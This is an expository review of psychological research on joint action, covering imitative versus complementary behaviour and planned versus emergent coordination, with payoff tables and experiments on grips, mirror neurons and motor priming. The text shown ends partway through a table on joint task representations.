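# Complementary and Imitative Behaviour in Joint Action, and What It Means for Teams of Artificial Agents

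## What the two distinctions mean

Psychologists use "joint action" to mean people acting on the world together, as when they carry a table, play a duet or hand over a mug of tea. If one person holds out the mug by its handle, between thumb and index finger, the other takes it by closing a whole hand round the body, since the handle is not free. Their grips differ, but both want the same result, and neither could hand over the mug alone.

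Research on scenes like this draws two distinctions. The first is between imitation, where partners do the same thing, and complementary action, where they do different things that fit together. The second is between coordination that comes from each partner having a plan for the joint result and coordination that arises without a plan, because each partner perceives the other and this shapes how they move. It is easy to assume that the two distinctions match, so that copying happens automatically and dividing up a task takes planning. Whether this is right matters to anyone who studies human cooperation. It matters as much to people who build robots and software agents, because a designer who wants agents to take different parts of a task needs to know whether to give them a joint plan first.

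### Joint action

In *Joint action*, Sebanz, Bekkering and Knoblich (2006) defined a joint action as a social interaction in which two or more individuals coordinate their actions in space and time to change something in the environment. Most of the field still uses this as its working definition. They proposed that success depends on partners' abilities to share representations (hold in mind some of the same information about the object and the task), predict each other's actions, and combine the predicted effects of both people's actions. With the mug, the receiver registers that the giver has the handle, anticipates when the giver will let go, and closes a hand early enough that the mug is never unsupported.

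The 2006 definition does not mention intentions. Philosophers generally agree that acting together requires a shared intention, as Knoblich, Butterfill and Sebanz (2011) note in *Psychological Research on Joint Action*, but they disagree deeply about what a shared intention is. The definition lets experimenters work without settling that question. In *Coordinating Joint Action* (2017), Butterfill still finds it too narrow. It requires researchers to decide which interactions are "social", and it seems to require that individuals do the coordinating themselves, although coordination sometimes simply happens to them. He instead defines a joint action as any event made up of the actions of two or more agents. This would include the movements of a shoal, if fish are agents.

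The broader definition also covers two strangers drinking tea at neighbouring tables, because together they make up an event. The 2006 definition excludes them because they neither coordinate their actions nor change anything together, and this contrast with the mug example is worth keeping. The 2006 definition is still better for sorting cases, as long as "social interaction" can include a machine partner.

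### Doing the same and doing something that fits

Imitation has a stricter meaning in psychology than in ordinary talk. Farmer, Ciaunica and Hamilton (2018), in *The functions of imitative behaviour in humans*, count an action as imitation if watching a model's movements causes the copier's body parts to move, relative to one another, as the model's do. *Enactivism and neonatal imitation* (2014) explains that the causal condition excludes movements that merely coincide with the model's and movements caused by something other than the model.

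People often act alike without imitating each other. *A Joint Action Perspective on Embodiment* (van der Wel, Sebanz and Knoblich, 2016) gives two everyday examples. Pedestrians set off together when the light turns green, and people sitting on the grass all run for the same gazebo when it starts to rain. Matching means doing the same as a partner, whether or not either has seen the other act, so imitation is one of several ways to match. As a rough test, if a pedestrian would still have set off with the other person hidden from view, the two were matching but not imitating.

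The test is only rough, because seeing a partner act can speed up an action that a person was going to perform anyway. Knoblich and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Brass, Bekkering and Prinz in which participants watched a finger on a screen either tap or lift. In one block they had to tap in response to any movement, and in another they had to lift. They knew in advance what to do, so the screen could not affect their choice, but they still tapped faster after seeing a tap and lifted faster after seeing a lift. This is automatic imitation, the tendency to respond faster with an action like the one just seen, even when this does not help the task. The experiment measured response speed, which is different from overt copying. The usual explanation is that seeing an action activates the observer's own programme for performing it.

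Sartori and Betti (2015), in *Complementary actions*, give the fullest account of complementary action, using the mug as their example and drawing on the Latin *complementum*, something that fills up. In their working definition, two or more individuals coordinate and mutually complete incongruent (unlike) actions. They add that unlikeness is not enough. A receiver who responds to the offered mug by folding both arms acts differently from the giver but completes nothing. The actions also need not happen at the same time. Schmitz, Wahn and Krüger (2023), in *Attention allocation in complementary joint action*, describe one friend who sets a mug down on the table by its handle and another who then picks it up with the whole hand.

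Sartori and Betti trace successful complementary interaction to four abilities:

1. simulating the other person's movements;
2. predicting what the other person will do next;
3. producing an appropriate response that differs from the action observed;
4. completing the interaction by combining the predicted effects of one's own action with those of the other's.

Most of this repeats the 2006 list. The third item is new, and it is the demanding one because people tend to imitate automatically and have to do something else instead, though a task that calls for complementary grips can reverse the usual speed advantage of imitation. The list also describes how people perform complementary actions. A robot arm that takes a mug safely has performed one whether or not it simulates a human hand internally. The outcome, two different actions that complete each other, is therefore a safer criterion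 than the four abilities for comparing people with machines.

A year later the definition had shifted. Sartori (2016), in *Complementary Actions*, has partners complete each other's actions "in a balanced way", and the third ability now covers a "congruent/incongruent response". On this wording, two people who lift a table by its two ends with the same grip and movement are acting in a complementary way, since each lift would be useless without the other. The wording has some merit because the outcome depends on both lifts, but it makes "complementary" mean little more than "cooperative" and removes the contrast with doing the same. In the narrower 2015 sense, a complementary action differs from a partner's and completes it towards a joint outcome. This sense keeps the contrast, and the two lifters' actions can be called "matching" instead.

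### Alike at one level, unlike at another

Whether two people moving a table are doing the same thing depends on how their actions are described. Sebanz and colleagues point out that the task sometimes calls for the same movement from both people, to keep the table level, and sometimes for different ones. If one person drags it with hands behind the back to avoid obstacles, the other does better to grasp it in front. *Causative role of left aIPS in coding shared goals* (2015), a study of the brain processes behind acting with an avatar, gives another example, in which one partner pushes the table while the other pulls. Their actions differ, but they want the table in the same place. The study calls such a goal both "in common" and "divided up".

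Marschner, Knoblich and Dignath (2026), in *Do Individual and Joint Action Goals Modulate Imitative Response Tendencies?*, sort these descriptions into levels, using a tower of bricks as an example. A movement goal is the movement to make, such as lifting the right arm. An action goal is what one's own act should achieve, such as putting this brick on that one. The goal of the whole task, building the tower, is a level above both. When partners pursue it together, it becomes a joint goal, which specifies what they should achieve between them.

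Their own experiment separates the two lower levels. A participant watches a virtual partner choose one of two playing cards, then sees two cards of their own, one a step higher and one a step lower than the partner's choice. Suppose the partner takes the eight of clubs, which is the higher of the partner's two cards and lies on the left. The participant has the seven and the nine and must complete an ascending run, so the nine is correct. Choosing it means picking the higher card, as the partner did, but if the nine is on the right, the participant has to press the right-hand key after watching a left-hand choice.

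| Level | Handing over a mug | Lifting a table from both ends | Completing a run of cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement goal | Unlike: finger and thumb on the handle, whole hand round the mug | Alike: both grip and heave | Unlike: left card, then right card |
| Action goal | Unlike: one gives, the other takes | Alike: each raises an end | Alike: each takes the higher card |
| Joint goal | Alike: the mug changes hands | Alike: the table is off the floor | Alike: the run ascends |

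The bottom row is the same throughout, and has to be, since partners with a joint goal have the same one. Likeness at that level therefore cannot separate imitative from complementary behaviour. The label has to attach to the movement or to the individual act, and a claim that a pair "complemented" or "copied" each other is incomplete until it names which. (Whether having a joint goal weakens the pull of a partner's movement is a separate and disputed question.)

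Even at a single level, two actions can match in one frame of reference and differ in another. When two people carry a table through a door, both travel towards the door, but one walks forwards and the other backwards. In a handshake, both partners offer the right hand. The hands match anatomically but not as mirror images, because each partner sees the other's hand on the opposite side from their own. Sartori and Betti accordingly treat the handshake as a non-matching response. Anyone labelling a pair of actions therefore has to choose a frame of reference as well as a level.

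### Planned and emergent coordination

The second distinction comes from Knoblich and colleagues. In planned coordination, each person acts on a representation of the desired joint outcome and of their own part in it. At minimum, a plan needs the outcome, one's own part, and some awareness that the outcome will not come about without another agent or force, which they write as "X". The plan need not specify who or what X is, or what X will do. A chimpanzee that needs a helper to pull in a tray of food has to represent the food and its own rope, but hardly anything about what the helper will do. Richer plans also include the partner's part, as when a footballer who is good at crosses and a team-mate who is good at headers each use that division of roles to interpret the other's runs. Researchers disagree about how much of a partner's task people usually represent.

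Emergent coordination comes from couplings between perception and action that, in their words, "make multiple individuals act in similar ways". It can occur between people who have no joint plan or common knowledge. They distinguish four sources of emergent coordination.

*Entrainment* is the tendency of rhythms to synchronize. Two people in rocking chairs who can see each other start rocking at the same tempo, even if their chairs naturally rock at different speeds. Theatre audiences go from uncoordinated applause to clapping in unison by slowing to about half their original pace.

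*Common affordances* are opportunities for action that an object offers to several people at once, as an arriving bus does to everyone at the stop. In 2011, Knoblich and colleagues listed them as a source of coordination because the idea was plausible, though they knew of no psychological experiment that had tested it.

*Perception–action matching* is the process behind automatic imitation, in which seeing an action activates the observer's own version of it. It is a mechanism inside one person, whereas matching in the ordinary sense is a relation between two people's actions. In a well-known demonstration, participants described photographs alongside an experimenters' assistant who kept either shaking her foot or rubbing her face. Participants did more of whichever action she was doing, without noticing.

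*Action simulation* goes a step further, with observers using the internal models that guide their own movements to predict how someone else's will turn out. Professional basketball players, for example, are more accurate than basketball reporters at predicting whether a shot will go in. Two people who form the same expectations then tend towards similar next moves. In their 2016 chapter, van der Wel and colleagues list only three sources and treat simulation as part of perception–action matching, so counting it separately here is a convenience.

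The phrase "in similar ways" in this definition fits the two pedestrians, the rocking chairs and the foot-shaking, but it may leave out some unplanned coordination. Suppose two people with no joint plan drift into *different* roles that complete each other. Their coordination is not planned, but because they do not act similarly, the 2011 wording does not clearly make it emergent either. Knoblich and colleagues say in their discussion that emergent coordination alone does not let people share out the parts of a task, and that this takes planning. They also list, among the open questions, whether emergent coordination plays a part in how partners come by their roles. That question is hard even to pose if emergent coordination is defined by similarity.

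Their own evidence contains hints that perception can push people towards unlike behaviour. When pairs swung hand-held pendulums side by side, each person trying to keep their own tempo, they drifted towards one of two stable patterns, swinging either together or exactly half a cycle apart, with one pendulum at the front when the other was at the back. The second pattern is a difference in timing, though, and involves no division of labour.

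A better argument comes from learning. Farmer and colleagues hold that people learn to link what they see with what they do when the two regularly occur together. Imitative links are strong because people watch their own hands all day. But giving goes with taking just as regularly, and experiments show that seeing a hand held out for a handshake readies the hand that would shake it, while seeing a hand around an apple readies the mirror-image hand. Training can even reverse the usual link. After people practised moving their index finger while watching someone's little finger move, and vice versa, their motor systems responded more strongly to the mismatched movement than to the matching one. So the mechanism doesn't require similarity. It can link any perception and action that experience has paired, and "similar ways" describes the common case. These findings don't address the harder possibility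 that strangers facing an unfamiliar task might sort themselves into roles without a convention to rely on.

Butterfill's later chapter drops the clause. It redefines planned coordination as coordination driven by a collective goal-state, a mental state or structure of states that directs several agents' actions to one outcome. Coordination that no such state drives is emergent. Complementary roles without a plan now count as emergent, and whether they ever occur becomes a question for experiments. Butterfill also counts coordination as emergent when it results from each partner holding in mind a task that only one of them will perform. The 2011 chapter listed shared task representations among the supports of planning, so the two texts could classify the same pair differently. The classification of a case therefore depends on whether a representation of the joint outcome is driving what the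 partners do, and it remains to be seen how sharp that line is.

### The distinctions crossed

If copying always emerged and complementing always took a plan, two cells of the following table would be empty.

| | Imitative | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| **Planned** | A dance pupil repeats the teacher's step so that the two can perform it together | Two people work a two-handed saw, one pulling while the other lets it run |
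| **Emergent** | A listener rubs her face after her companion does, without noticing | A spectator leans left as a performer on a balancing roller tips to the right |

Planned imitation is clearly possible, so the two distinctions do not line up. The doubtful case is complementary action without a plan. Sebanz and Shiffrar, whose 2007 study Knoblich and colleagues review, measured how people's bodies tilted while they watched someone balance along a wobbly foam roller. When performer and spectator faced the same way, spectators involuntarily leaned against the fall. The lean meets only half of Sartori and Betti's definition of complementary action, because it differed from the performer's movement but did not help the performer balance. Knoblich and colleagues also attribute the lean to the intention that spectators read into the performer, which makes it more than a reflex. A convincing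 example would need partners whose different actions complete a task together without a joint plan.

The same planning process can handle both matching and differing actions. In *Representing relations between individual contributions* (Friebe, Sebanz and Knoblich, 2026), pairs sat side by side, and each person turned a black-and-white block left or right so that the two blocks together made a prescribed pattern. Before the pattern appeared, an equals sign could indicate that their turns would be the same, or a crossed-out equals sign that they would differ. A second cue could show a participant the partner's turn. Someone who knows that the turns differ and that the partner will turn left can work out that they should turn right. Two partners who both turn left are matching but not imitating each other, because each responds to the pattern. The plan represents the relation between the two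 parts, which can be "same" or "different". In an earlier experiment by Kourtis and colleagues, on which this study builds, pairs formed joint hand shapes faster when they knew from a cue whether their shapes would be the same or different.

### Tasks that reward the same choice, and tasks that reward different ones

Some tasks call for likeness and others punish it, whatever the people involved would find natural. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, puts this in payoff tables. In each cell the first number is what you receive and the second what your partner receives. Suppose you are carrying a table together and must each head for one of two doors:

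| | Partner: left door | Partner: right door |
|---|---|---|
| **You: left door** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **You: right door** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Either door will do if both choose it. A table with the opposite character comes from *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026), a theoretical paper on populations of agents, in which two players each choose to Go or to Defer:

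| | Partner: Go | Partner: Defer |
|---|---|---|
| **You: Go** | −1, −1 | 6, 2 |
| **You: Defer** | 2, 6 | 3, 3 |

Each player's best reply is the opposite of the other's action. If the partner defers, a player gets 6 by going and 3 by deferring. If the partner goes, a player gets 2 by deferring and loses 1 by going. If both defer, each gets 3, but this does not last because either could get 6 by switching to Go.

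Players do poorly in both games when they have to guess. Two carriers who each pick a door at random meet half the time and average 0.5. In the second game, the stable way to randomise is for each player to go half the time, because the partner then gains nothing by favouring either action. A quarter of encounters end in collision, at −1 each, a quarter in mutual deference, at 3 each, and half with one player going and the other deferring, for an average of 4. The overall average is 2.5. If a signal visible to both players assigns the roles at random, and both obey it, one player goes and the other defers in every encounter, and the average rises by 1.5 to 4. Obeying the signal is in each player's interest as long as the other obeys it too.

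Two players with the same information and the same fixed rule will always make the same choice. This solves the door game, but in the Go-and-Defer game it means they never reach the high-payoff cells unless something makes them differ, such as a signal, a coin toss or different histories. Processes that make people act alike therefore help with one kind of task and hinder the other. They hinder less if one partner moves first where the other can see. A carrier who sees which door the other has picked need only copy, and a player who sees Go need only choose Defer. Neither reply requires a joint plan, which gives some reason to expect that the empty-looking cell of the earlier table can be filled.

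Economists and psychologists use "complementary" differently. Economists call actions in the same-choice game strategic *complements* and those in the different-choice game strategic *substitutes*, as *Some coordination problems are harder than others* (2023) does, so the economist's complements are the psychologist's matching actions. Philosophers distinguish correlative from complementary equilibria, as a review of Cailin O'Connor's book *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019) does. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. In the review's example, two people each demand a share of some resource and receive what they asked for if the demands are compatible, or a fallback payment if they are not. Asking for half each is a correlative equilibrium because both do the same thing, while one asking for 70 per cent and the other for 30 is a complementary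 equilibrium.

Choosing differently also gets harder as the group grows. Three people with two options can all choose the same one, but they cannot all choose differently, so the best they can do is limit the clashes. *Some coordination problems are harder than others* considers networks in which each player plays such a game with each neighbour. It shows that finding the outcome with the highest potential, a single score for how well the whole network's choices fit together, is computationally tractable when the games reward matching choices. When the games reward different choices, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

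## Responding to another person's grip

A payoff table lists what a task rewards, but not how people respond to seeing someone else act. If seeing a grip always prepared the observer to make the same grip, the receiver would have to suppress a wrong impulse every time someone handed over a mug. Experimenters have tested whether seeing a grip has this effect by showing people a hand on an object, asking them to grip one themselves, and timing the response.

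### Measuring the pull of a seen action

Researchers measure automatic imitation by comparing response times in two kinds of trial. In a congruent trial, the participant makes the same movement as a hand on a screen, and in an incongruent trial, a different one. A separate cue, such as a colour, tells the participant which movement to make, so the movement of the hand on the screen is irrelevant to the task. If people still respond faster in congruent trials, the seen movement has influenced them, and the size of the difference indicates how strongly. The difference can be small. In an experiment with two kinds of grip, Poljac, van Schie and Bekkering (2009), in *Understanding the flexibility of action–perception coupling*, measured 464 milliseconds for responses that matched the grip on the screen and 476 milliseconds for those that did not.

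Boyer, Longo and Bertenthal (2012) list similar gaps in response times for movements of the fingers, arms, legs and head, and ask whether they involve imitation. A lifting finger also moves upwards, and people tend to respond in the direction of whatever they see, living or not. When experimenters arrange the hands so that the matching finger lies on the opposite side, the advantage for matching movements shrinks a good deal and sometimes partly reverses. So a gap is evidence that the seen movement had an effect, but further controls are needed to show that the effect was a tendency to copy.

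### The grip task

The object in the grip task is a cylinder about as thick as a mug, with a much thinner cylinder on top. A whole hand fits round the base, while the top suits a precision grip, between thumb and index finger. A trial in Poljac and colleagues' version has three steps:

1. The participant holds down a start button and sees a picture of a virtual actor sitting still near the object.
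2. One second later a new picture replaces the first. The actor now has the object in a whole-hand grip or a precision grip, and the change of picture looks like a movement of the hand.
3. The participant chooses a grip, lets go of the button and takes hold of a real copy of the object on the table.

The experimenters measured response time from the second picture to the release of the button. They told participants to decide before moving, so that this time would reflect the choice of grip and not the reach.

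Participants copy the actor's grip in one part of the experiment and use the other grip in another. Comparing the two parts directly would reveal little about the effect of seeing a hand, because "use the other one" may be a harder instruction. Van Schie, van Waterschoot and Bekkering, who ran the first version in 2008, avoided this problem with colour trials, which made up 40 per cent of the total. In these trials the object on the screen changed colour, and the colour alone determined the correct grip. Every participant therefore made the same responses to the same pictures under both instructions, so if the instruction changed the response times, it must have changed the effect of seeing the grip.

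When people copied the actor's grip in the other trials, they responded to the colour faster if the correct grip happened to match the actor's. Using the opposite grip in the other trials reversed this effect, so people responded faster when the correct grip differed from the actor's. Sixteen people took part in the second of the 2008 experiments, and their colour responses averaged 576 ms, according to the statistics Poljac and colleagues give when comparing the two studies. One grip goes to the top of the object and the other to the bottom. Van Schie's team found that this difference in position made responses quicker overall in the copying part but did not produce the reversal.

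This is strong evidence against the view that seeing an action obliges the observer to prepare a copy of it. It is less clearly evidence about complementary action. Participants do the opposite of the actor on the screen because the instructions require it. Their grip on the real object does nothing for the actor, and no joint outcome depends on the two grips being different. The task measures how people produce an action unlike the one they see, which complementary action often requires.

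### Habit, rule or response to a person

A sceptic could argue that the reversal comes merely from following a rule. After many trials of "use the other grip", the rule affects the colour trials too. Repetition might build a habit that links seeing one grip to performing the other, as training with mismatched finger movements can do. Or people might keep the instruction in mind because they will soon need it again, and this might prime the opposite grip for as long as they do.

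Poljac and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the effects of habit and instruction. They gave 20 students more practice, with 192 trials of copying and 192 of using the other grip, compared with 120 in the earlier study. They also alternated runs of six grip trials and six colour trials instead of mixing them. Before each run, a notice on the screen announced which kind was coming and stayed there until the participant was ready. A habit should have grown stronger with the extra practice and carried over into the colour runs, whereas an instruction that people could temporarily put aside should not have affected those runs.

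The reversal disappeared. People responded to the colour slightly faster when the grips matched (the 12 ms gap above), and the gap did not differ reliably between the two instructions. The experimenters also checked the first trial of each colour run, in case the effect of practice faded quickly. Those trials showed no sign of a reversal either, with responses averaging 515 ms for matching grips and 523 ms for different ones.

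This counts against the simplest habit explanation, in which pairing a sight with a movement often enough links them wherever the sight appears. It counts much less against a habit tied to a context, because people can learn to respond differently in different settings, and a separate, announced run of colour trials is a different setting from the grip trials. In the 2008 study, the colour trials were mixed in with the grip trials, so a context-bound habit would have carried over there but not in the later study, and this is what happened. Poljac and colleagues know that learning theorists appeal to context. They reply that similar amounts of training produced a reversal in one study and none in the other, but the studies also differed in context.

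Responses were also faster in the later study, averaging 470 ms, about a tenth of a second less than in the earlier one. Sartori and Betti cite evidence that an observer's readiness to copy an action arises about 150 ms after it appears, and readiness to follow a rule about 300 ms after. People who respond quickly may therefore give a rule less time to take effect. Poljac and colleagues attribute the greater speed to better preparation, which fits their account, but comparing two separate groups cannot show which difference between them mattered.

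They favour the explanation that people hold a representation of the task in mind, which temporarily overrides the older links between seeing and doing, but they accept that the evidence for it "stays indirect". They also suggest that the brain has two routes from seeing to acting, one direct and one that goals can adjust, as in a model that Erlhagen and colleagues had already built for robots that learn by imitation. On this account, people rely on the direct route when a task is clear and predictable, and on the adjustable one when demands change from moment to moment. This is still a version of rule-following, so their experiment weakens the sceptical explanation based on habit but not the one based on rules.

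If a rule is enough to produce the reversal, the reversal should occur even when participants see no hand. Ocampo, Kritikos and Cunnington (2011), in *How Frontoparietal Brain Regions Mediate Imitative and Complementary Actions*, tested this with 12 people. In one condition participants watched an arm reach for a wineglass with a whole-hand or a precision grip. In the other they saw an arrow pointing up or down, and either followed it or went the opposite way. In a small share of trials, a colour overrode the instruction, as before. The table gives the average response times in those trials.

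| Cue on the screen | Instruction in the other trials | Response like the cue | Response unlike the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | Copy | 631 ms | 709 ms |
| Hand | Use the other grip | 696 ms | 641 ms |
| Arrow | Follow | 583 ms | 682 ms |
| Arrow | Go the opposite way | 654 ms | 623 ms |

Hands and arrows both produced a reversal, and the statistical analysis found no difference between them. An arrow has no intention and no action that someone could help complete, so the reversal in this kind of task does not depend on seeing another person act. With only 12 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest difference between hands and arrows. Technical problems also forced the researchers to collect response times after the brain scans, from people who had already done the task once. But the four rows are consistent with the rest of the evidence. People have a weak tendency to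 match, which shows when they have no other instruction in mind, and a simple instruction can reverse it within minutes.

### What happens in the brain

Equal response times can come from different processes, so researchers use brain imaging to look for differences. The usual method, functional magnetic resonance imaging, tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. Much of the argument concerns mirror neurons, which were first found in monkeys and fire both when the animal performs an action and when it sees a similar one. Researchers infer a corresponding system in people from brain regions that are active in both situations, mainly the inferior frontal gyrus, low in the frontal lobe, and the inferior parietal lobule, further back. If that system only reproduced the actions people see, it should be most active when they imitate.

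Newman-Norlund, van Schie and colleagues (2007), in *The mirror neuron system is more active during complementary compared with imitative action*, scanned people who watched an actor grip an object and then prepared either the same grip or the complementary one. The signal was stronger when people prepared the complementary grip, in the right inferior frontal gyrus and in both inferior parietal lobules. Sartori, Betti and Castiello (2013), in *When mirroring is not enough*, offer a possible explanation. Some mirror neurons respond only when the observed and performed actions are identical, but others also respond when the match is looser, and this second kind might link an action to a different one that serves the same goal.

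Ocampo and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. The same regions are active when people hold back an obvious response and choose a less obvious one, so the stronger signal may come from the effort of overriding a tendency to copy. In their scans, the difference between hands and arrows was clear only when people were told to copy or follow. With hands, the right parietal and frontal regions were more active when people made the matching grip, and with arrows, when they went against the arrow. Under the opposite instruction, neither kind of response raised activity above the baseline, although response times differed.

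The results of the two studies are hard to compare, though they look contradictory. The frontal region in the 2011 study lies further forward and higher than the one in the earlier study, and it did not reach significance after correction for the number of places examined (p = 0.174). Ocampo and colleagues included it because other studies had implicated the area. They also chose both regions because the contrast between like and unlike responses depended on the cue and the instruction, so follow-up tests were bound to find some difference between hands and arrows. And they ran no separate scan to establish which parts of each person's brain had mirror properties. Their results give some reason to think that people process a hand differently from an arrow when copying, but very little information about how people produce unlike actions.

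Kokal, Gazzola and Keysers (2009), in *Acting together in and beyond the mirror neuron system*, ran that separate scan, using a task with a real joint outcome. They doubted that mirror neurons alone could support joint action. In the monkey recordings they cite, 31.5 per cent of the mirror neurons matched an observed action in both goal and means, and 60.9 per cent matched it only in goal. The remaining 7.6 per cent had a different relation to the observed action. A few of these linked complementary actions, firing for example both when the monkey grasped something and when it saw someone put something down. But each cell's link was fixed from trial to trial. Joint action can require switching between like and unlike movements within seconds, and nobody has seen mirror neurons change their links that fast without long training.

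In their experiment, a participant lay in the scanner with a small box on the abdomen. The box had two sticks, like the hands of a clock. The experimenter, standing beside the scanner, controlled the upper stick and the participant the lower one. Before each trial the participant heard the word "angle" or "straight". The experimenter then pushed the upper stick left or right, and the participant had to move the lower one so that the two sticks made that shape. An angle required a move to the same side as the experimenter's, and a straight line a move to the opposite side, so the participant needed both the word and the experimenter's move to choose the right direction. The pair won the trial only if both sticks arrived within 200 ms of each other, so each had to adjust to the other's speed.

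The eighteen participants also did blocks of trials in which they only watched the experimenter's stick, only moved their own, or only listened to the instructions. The study treated regions active in both watching and moving as the probable mirror system. It treated regions whose activity in the joint game exceeded the sum of the separate parts as combining the two people's actions. These combining regions lay mostly beside the probable mirror system, in parts of the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes. Kokal and colleagues conclude that the mirror system translates both partners' actions into a common form, which other regions use to work out what to do.

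The more important finding for the contrast between copying and complementing is that, at the points of strongest activity in both sets of regions, activity did not differ between "angle" and "straight" trials. Moving to the same side as the partner and moving to the opposite side appear to make similar demands when both serve a joint result. One would expect this if people work out their move from the shape and the partner's move, and any likeness between the two moves is a by-product. The comparison of the game with the sum of its parts is cruder evidence, because a game also brings time pressure, concentration and points to win, any of which could raise activity beyond the sum. For a second experiment, half of the participants returned and played with either a human partner, who adapted to them, or a computer, which did not. Both sets of regions were more active with the human, but the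 result does not separate the effect of playing with a person from that of playing with a partner that adapts.

### A request that nobody has to answer

In all these tasks, people respond to another person's action with a different one because they were told to. A group at the University of Padua studied people who had no such instruction. They used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a brief magnetic pulse over the motor cortex, the part of the brain that drives movement, makes particular muscles twitch. Electrodes on the skin record the twitch. The readier the muscle already was, the larger the twitch, so the method can detect preparation in people who are sitting still. The researchers recorded from a muscle that moves the index finger and one that moves the little finger. A whole-hand grip uses both, and a precision grip uses only the first. The size of the little-finger muscle's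 twitch therefore indicates which grip an observer is preparing.

In the basic video that Sartori and colleagues describe, an actor grasps a thermos with a whole-hand grip and fills three small coffee cups nearby. The actor then stretches towards a fourth cup, which is out of the actor's reach but close to the viewer, who would need a precision grip to pick it up. When the actor first grasped the thermos, both measured muscles in the viewer's hand were readier, matching the whole-hand grip on the screen. When the actor stretched towards the fourth cup, only the index-finger muscle was readier, which fits the precision grip that would help. The actor was still holding the thermos with the whole hand, so the viewer's muscles no longer matched the visible grip.

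A second video reverses the grips. The actor holds a spoonful of sugar in a precision grip and stretches towards a distant mug that takes a whole-hand grip to pick up. *The left side of motor resonance* (2014) reports results for both videos with a left-handed actor. When the actor reached out with the spoon, the little-finger muscle in the viewer's left hand became readier than earlier in the video. When the actor reached out with the thermos, the muscle was less ready than while viewers watched an action that called for no response. A general increase in alertness cannot explain this pattern, since the muscle's readiness rose with one video and fell with the other.

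To find out when the change happens, Sartori and Castiello (2013, *When emulation becomes reciprocity*) gave viewers pulses at five points, each tied to a landmark in the actor's movement. At the fourth point, the actor's hand began to veer noticeably towards the distant cup. In the control video, the hand instead returned to its starting position, with the cup still in view. The viewers' muscles already responded differently to the two videos at the fourth point, before the request had become explicit. People seem to pick up the direction of a movement early and prepare for where it will lead.

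The control rules out the possibility that the nearby cup alone readied the viewer's grip. Seeing an object readies the grip that fits it, but the cup was equally visible in both videos, and only the stretching hand changed the muscles' readiness. The control does not rule out the possibility that attention explains the effect. A hand reaching towards a cup also directs the viewer's eyes there, and a cup that someone is looking at may ready a grip more strongly than one merely in view. Sartori and Castiello (2012) themselves suggest in *From simulation to reciprocity* that such requests draw attention to features of the scene that invite an unlike response. To settle the matter, an experiment would need something that draws attention to the cup equally well without signalling a request, such as a light falling on it.

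A twitch measures preparation, whereas *Social Motor Priming* (Betti, Chinellato and colleagues, 2019) examined actual movements. Its 16 participants watched an actress pour sugar with a spoon held in a precision grip and then either reach towards a distant mug or return her hand to the starting point. One to two and a half seconds after the video, a tone signalled whether to grasp a spoon with a precision grip or a mug with the whole hand. The two tones were equally frequent, so preparing for either one gave no overall advantage.

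When the actress had simply returned to the starting point, participants grasped the spoon faster than after a plain cross on the screen, and the mug more slowly, which is the usual advantage for a matching grip. After the request, the pattern reversed. Participants started towards the mug sooner and reached it faster. They were slower with the spoon and opened their fingers wider than it required, as if still partly prepared for the mug. The videos contained only precision grips, and nobody had trained the participants or told them to do the opposite, so neither of the explanations that complicate the results of the instructed task applies here. Attention could also explain these results, since looking at the mug would speed a grasp of the mug and slow a grasp of the spoon.

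Chinellato, Castiello and Sartori (2015), in *Motor interference in interactive contexts*, found interference even when the participant's grip matched the actor's, if the scene called for a different grip. Their 15 participants grasped a plastic fork with a precision grip while the sugar video was still playing. The signal to move came as the actor finished pouring, just before the hand set off towards the distant cup or back to the start. Participants started moving about a third of a second later when the actor went on to make the request. The movement itself took about as long in both conditions.

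Before their main experiment, Betti and colleagues showed the request to 50 other people and asked what it meant. Forty-six said the actress was asking for the mug, and all 50 said they would have picked it up. These answers make it hard to classify the muscle results as planned or emergent. Viewers have not agreed on a plan with the actress, who is on video and cannot coordinate with them. But they understand what she wants and what they could do about it, and those are the main parts of a plan for a joint outcome. The readiness may come from that understanding, or it may come from a learned link between an outstretched hand and giving, in which case the understanding accompanies the readiness without causing it.

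Sartori, Betti and colleagues (2015), in *Congruent and Incongruent Corticospinal Activations at the Level of Multiple Effectors*, studied responses to penalty kicks, which have no joint outcome. They showed 30 people a footballer shooting straight at the camera and recorded from a thigh muscle and a thumb muscle. At 1,350 ms, as the foot met the ball, the viewers' thigh muscle was readier than the thumb muscle, in line with the kick. At 1,750 ms, with the ball at its highest point, the thumb muscle was readier, in line with a save. The thumb muscle did not become readier during a kick to the side or a mimed kick without a ball. However, it was readier when viewers saw a ball lying still in the penalty area than during either of those kicks, so the presence of a ball within play accounts for part of the effect.

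A goalkeeper tries to stop the striker from scoring rather than work with them towards a joint outcome. Yet the shift from being ready to copy the observed movement to being ready to make a different, suitable one looks much as it does with the coffee cup, and it happens in under half a second. Preparing a different action therefore requires neither an instruction nor a partner with the same aim. In both situations, something familiar is heading towards the viewer, whether a hand reaching for a cup or a ball in flight, and the viewer has a lifetime of experience of what to do next.

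## Whether a shared goal switches off copying

People can prepare an action unlike the one they see without sharing a goal with the person they are watching, as a goalkeeper does when facing a penalty. Planned coordination is supposed to also remove the pull towards copying, because partners who both have the joint outcome in mind can treat each other's actions as parts of a shared plan. To test this, experimenters show people the same actions with and without a joint goal and measure how much worse they perform when they act differently from their partner.

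### Three ways to hold a joint task in mind

How a joint goal should affect copying depends on what else people have in mind when they pursue it. In the doctoral dissertation *Acting in the We-Mode*, Marschner (2025) describes three possible structures for a joint task representation, meaning what a person has in mind about the task, the partner's part and how the parts relate.

The *minimal* structure is a plan that contains only the joint outcome, one's own part and the unspecified X. For example, colleagues clearing a table after lunch can each carry away their own dishes and check only whether the table is empty.

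The *parallel* structure adds a plan for the partner's part alongside one's own. This would explain why, in a study by Kourtis and colleagues, brain activity in people about to coordinate a reach with a partner resembled that of someone about to reach with both hands. A person with both plans in mind can check that the partner is on course and adjust their own timing.

The *relational* structure specifies how the two parts must fit. In Marschner's example, two people balance a tray of champagne glasses. Neither can plan their own side separately, because the two sides must be at the same height. The most direct evidence that people sometimes plan like this comes from the joint hand shape experiment, in which the "same or different" cue helped pairs even when they did not yet know which shape to make.

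| Structure | What the plan contains | What it implies for copying |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | The outcome, my part, and an unspecified rest | No change, unless I can ignore my partner altogether |
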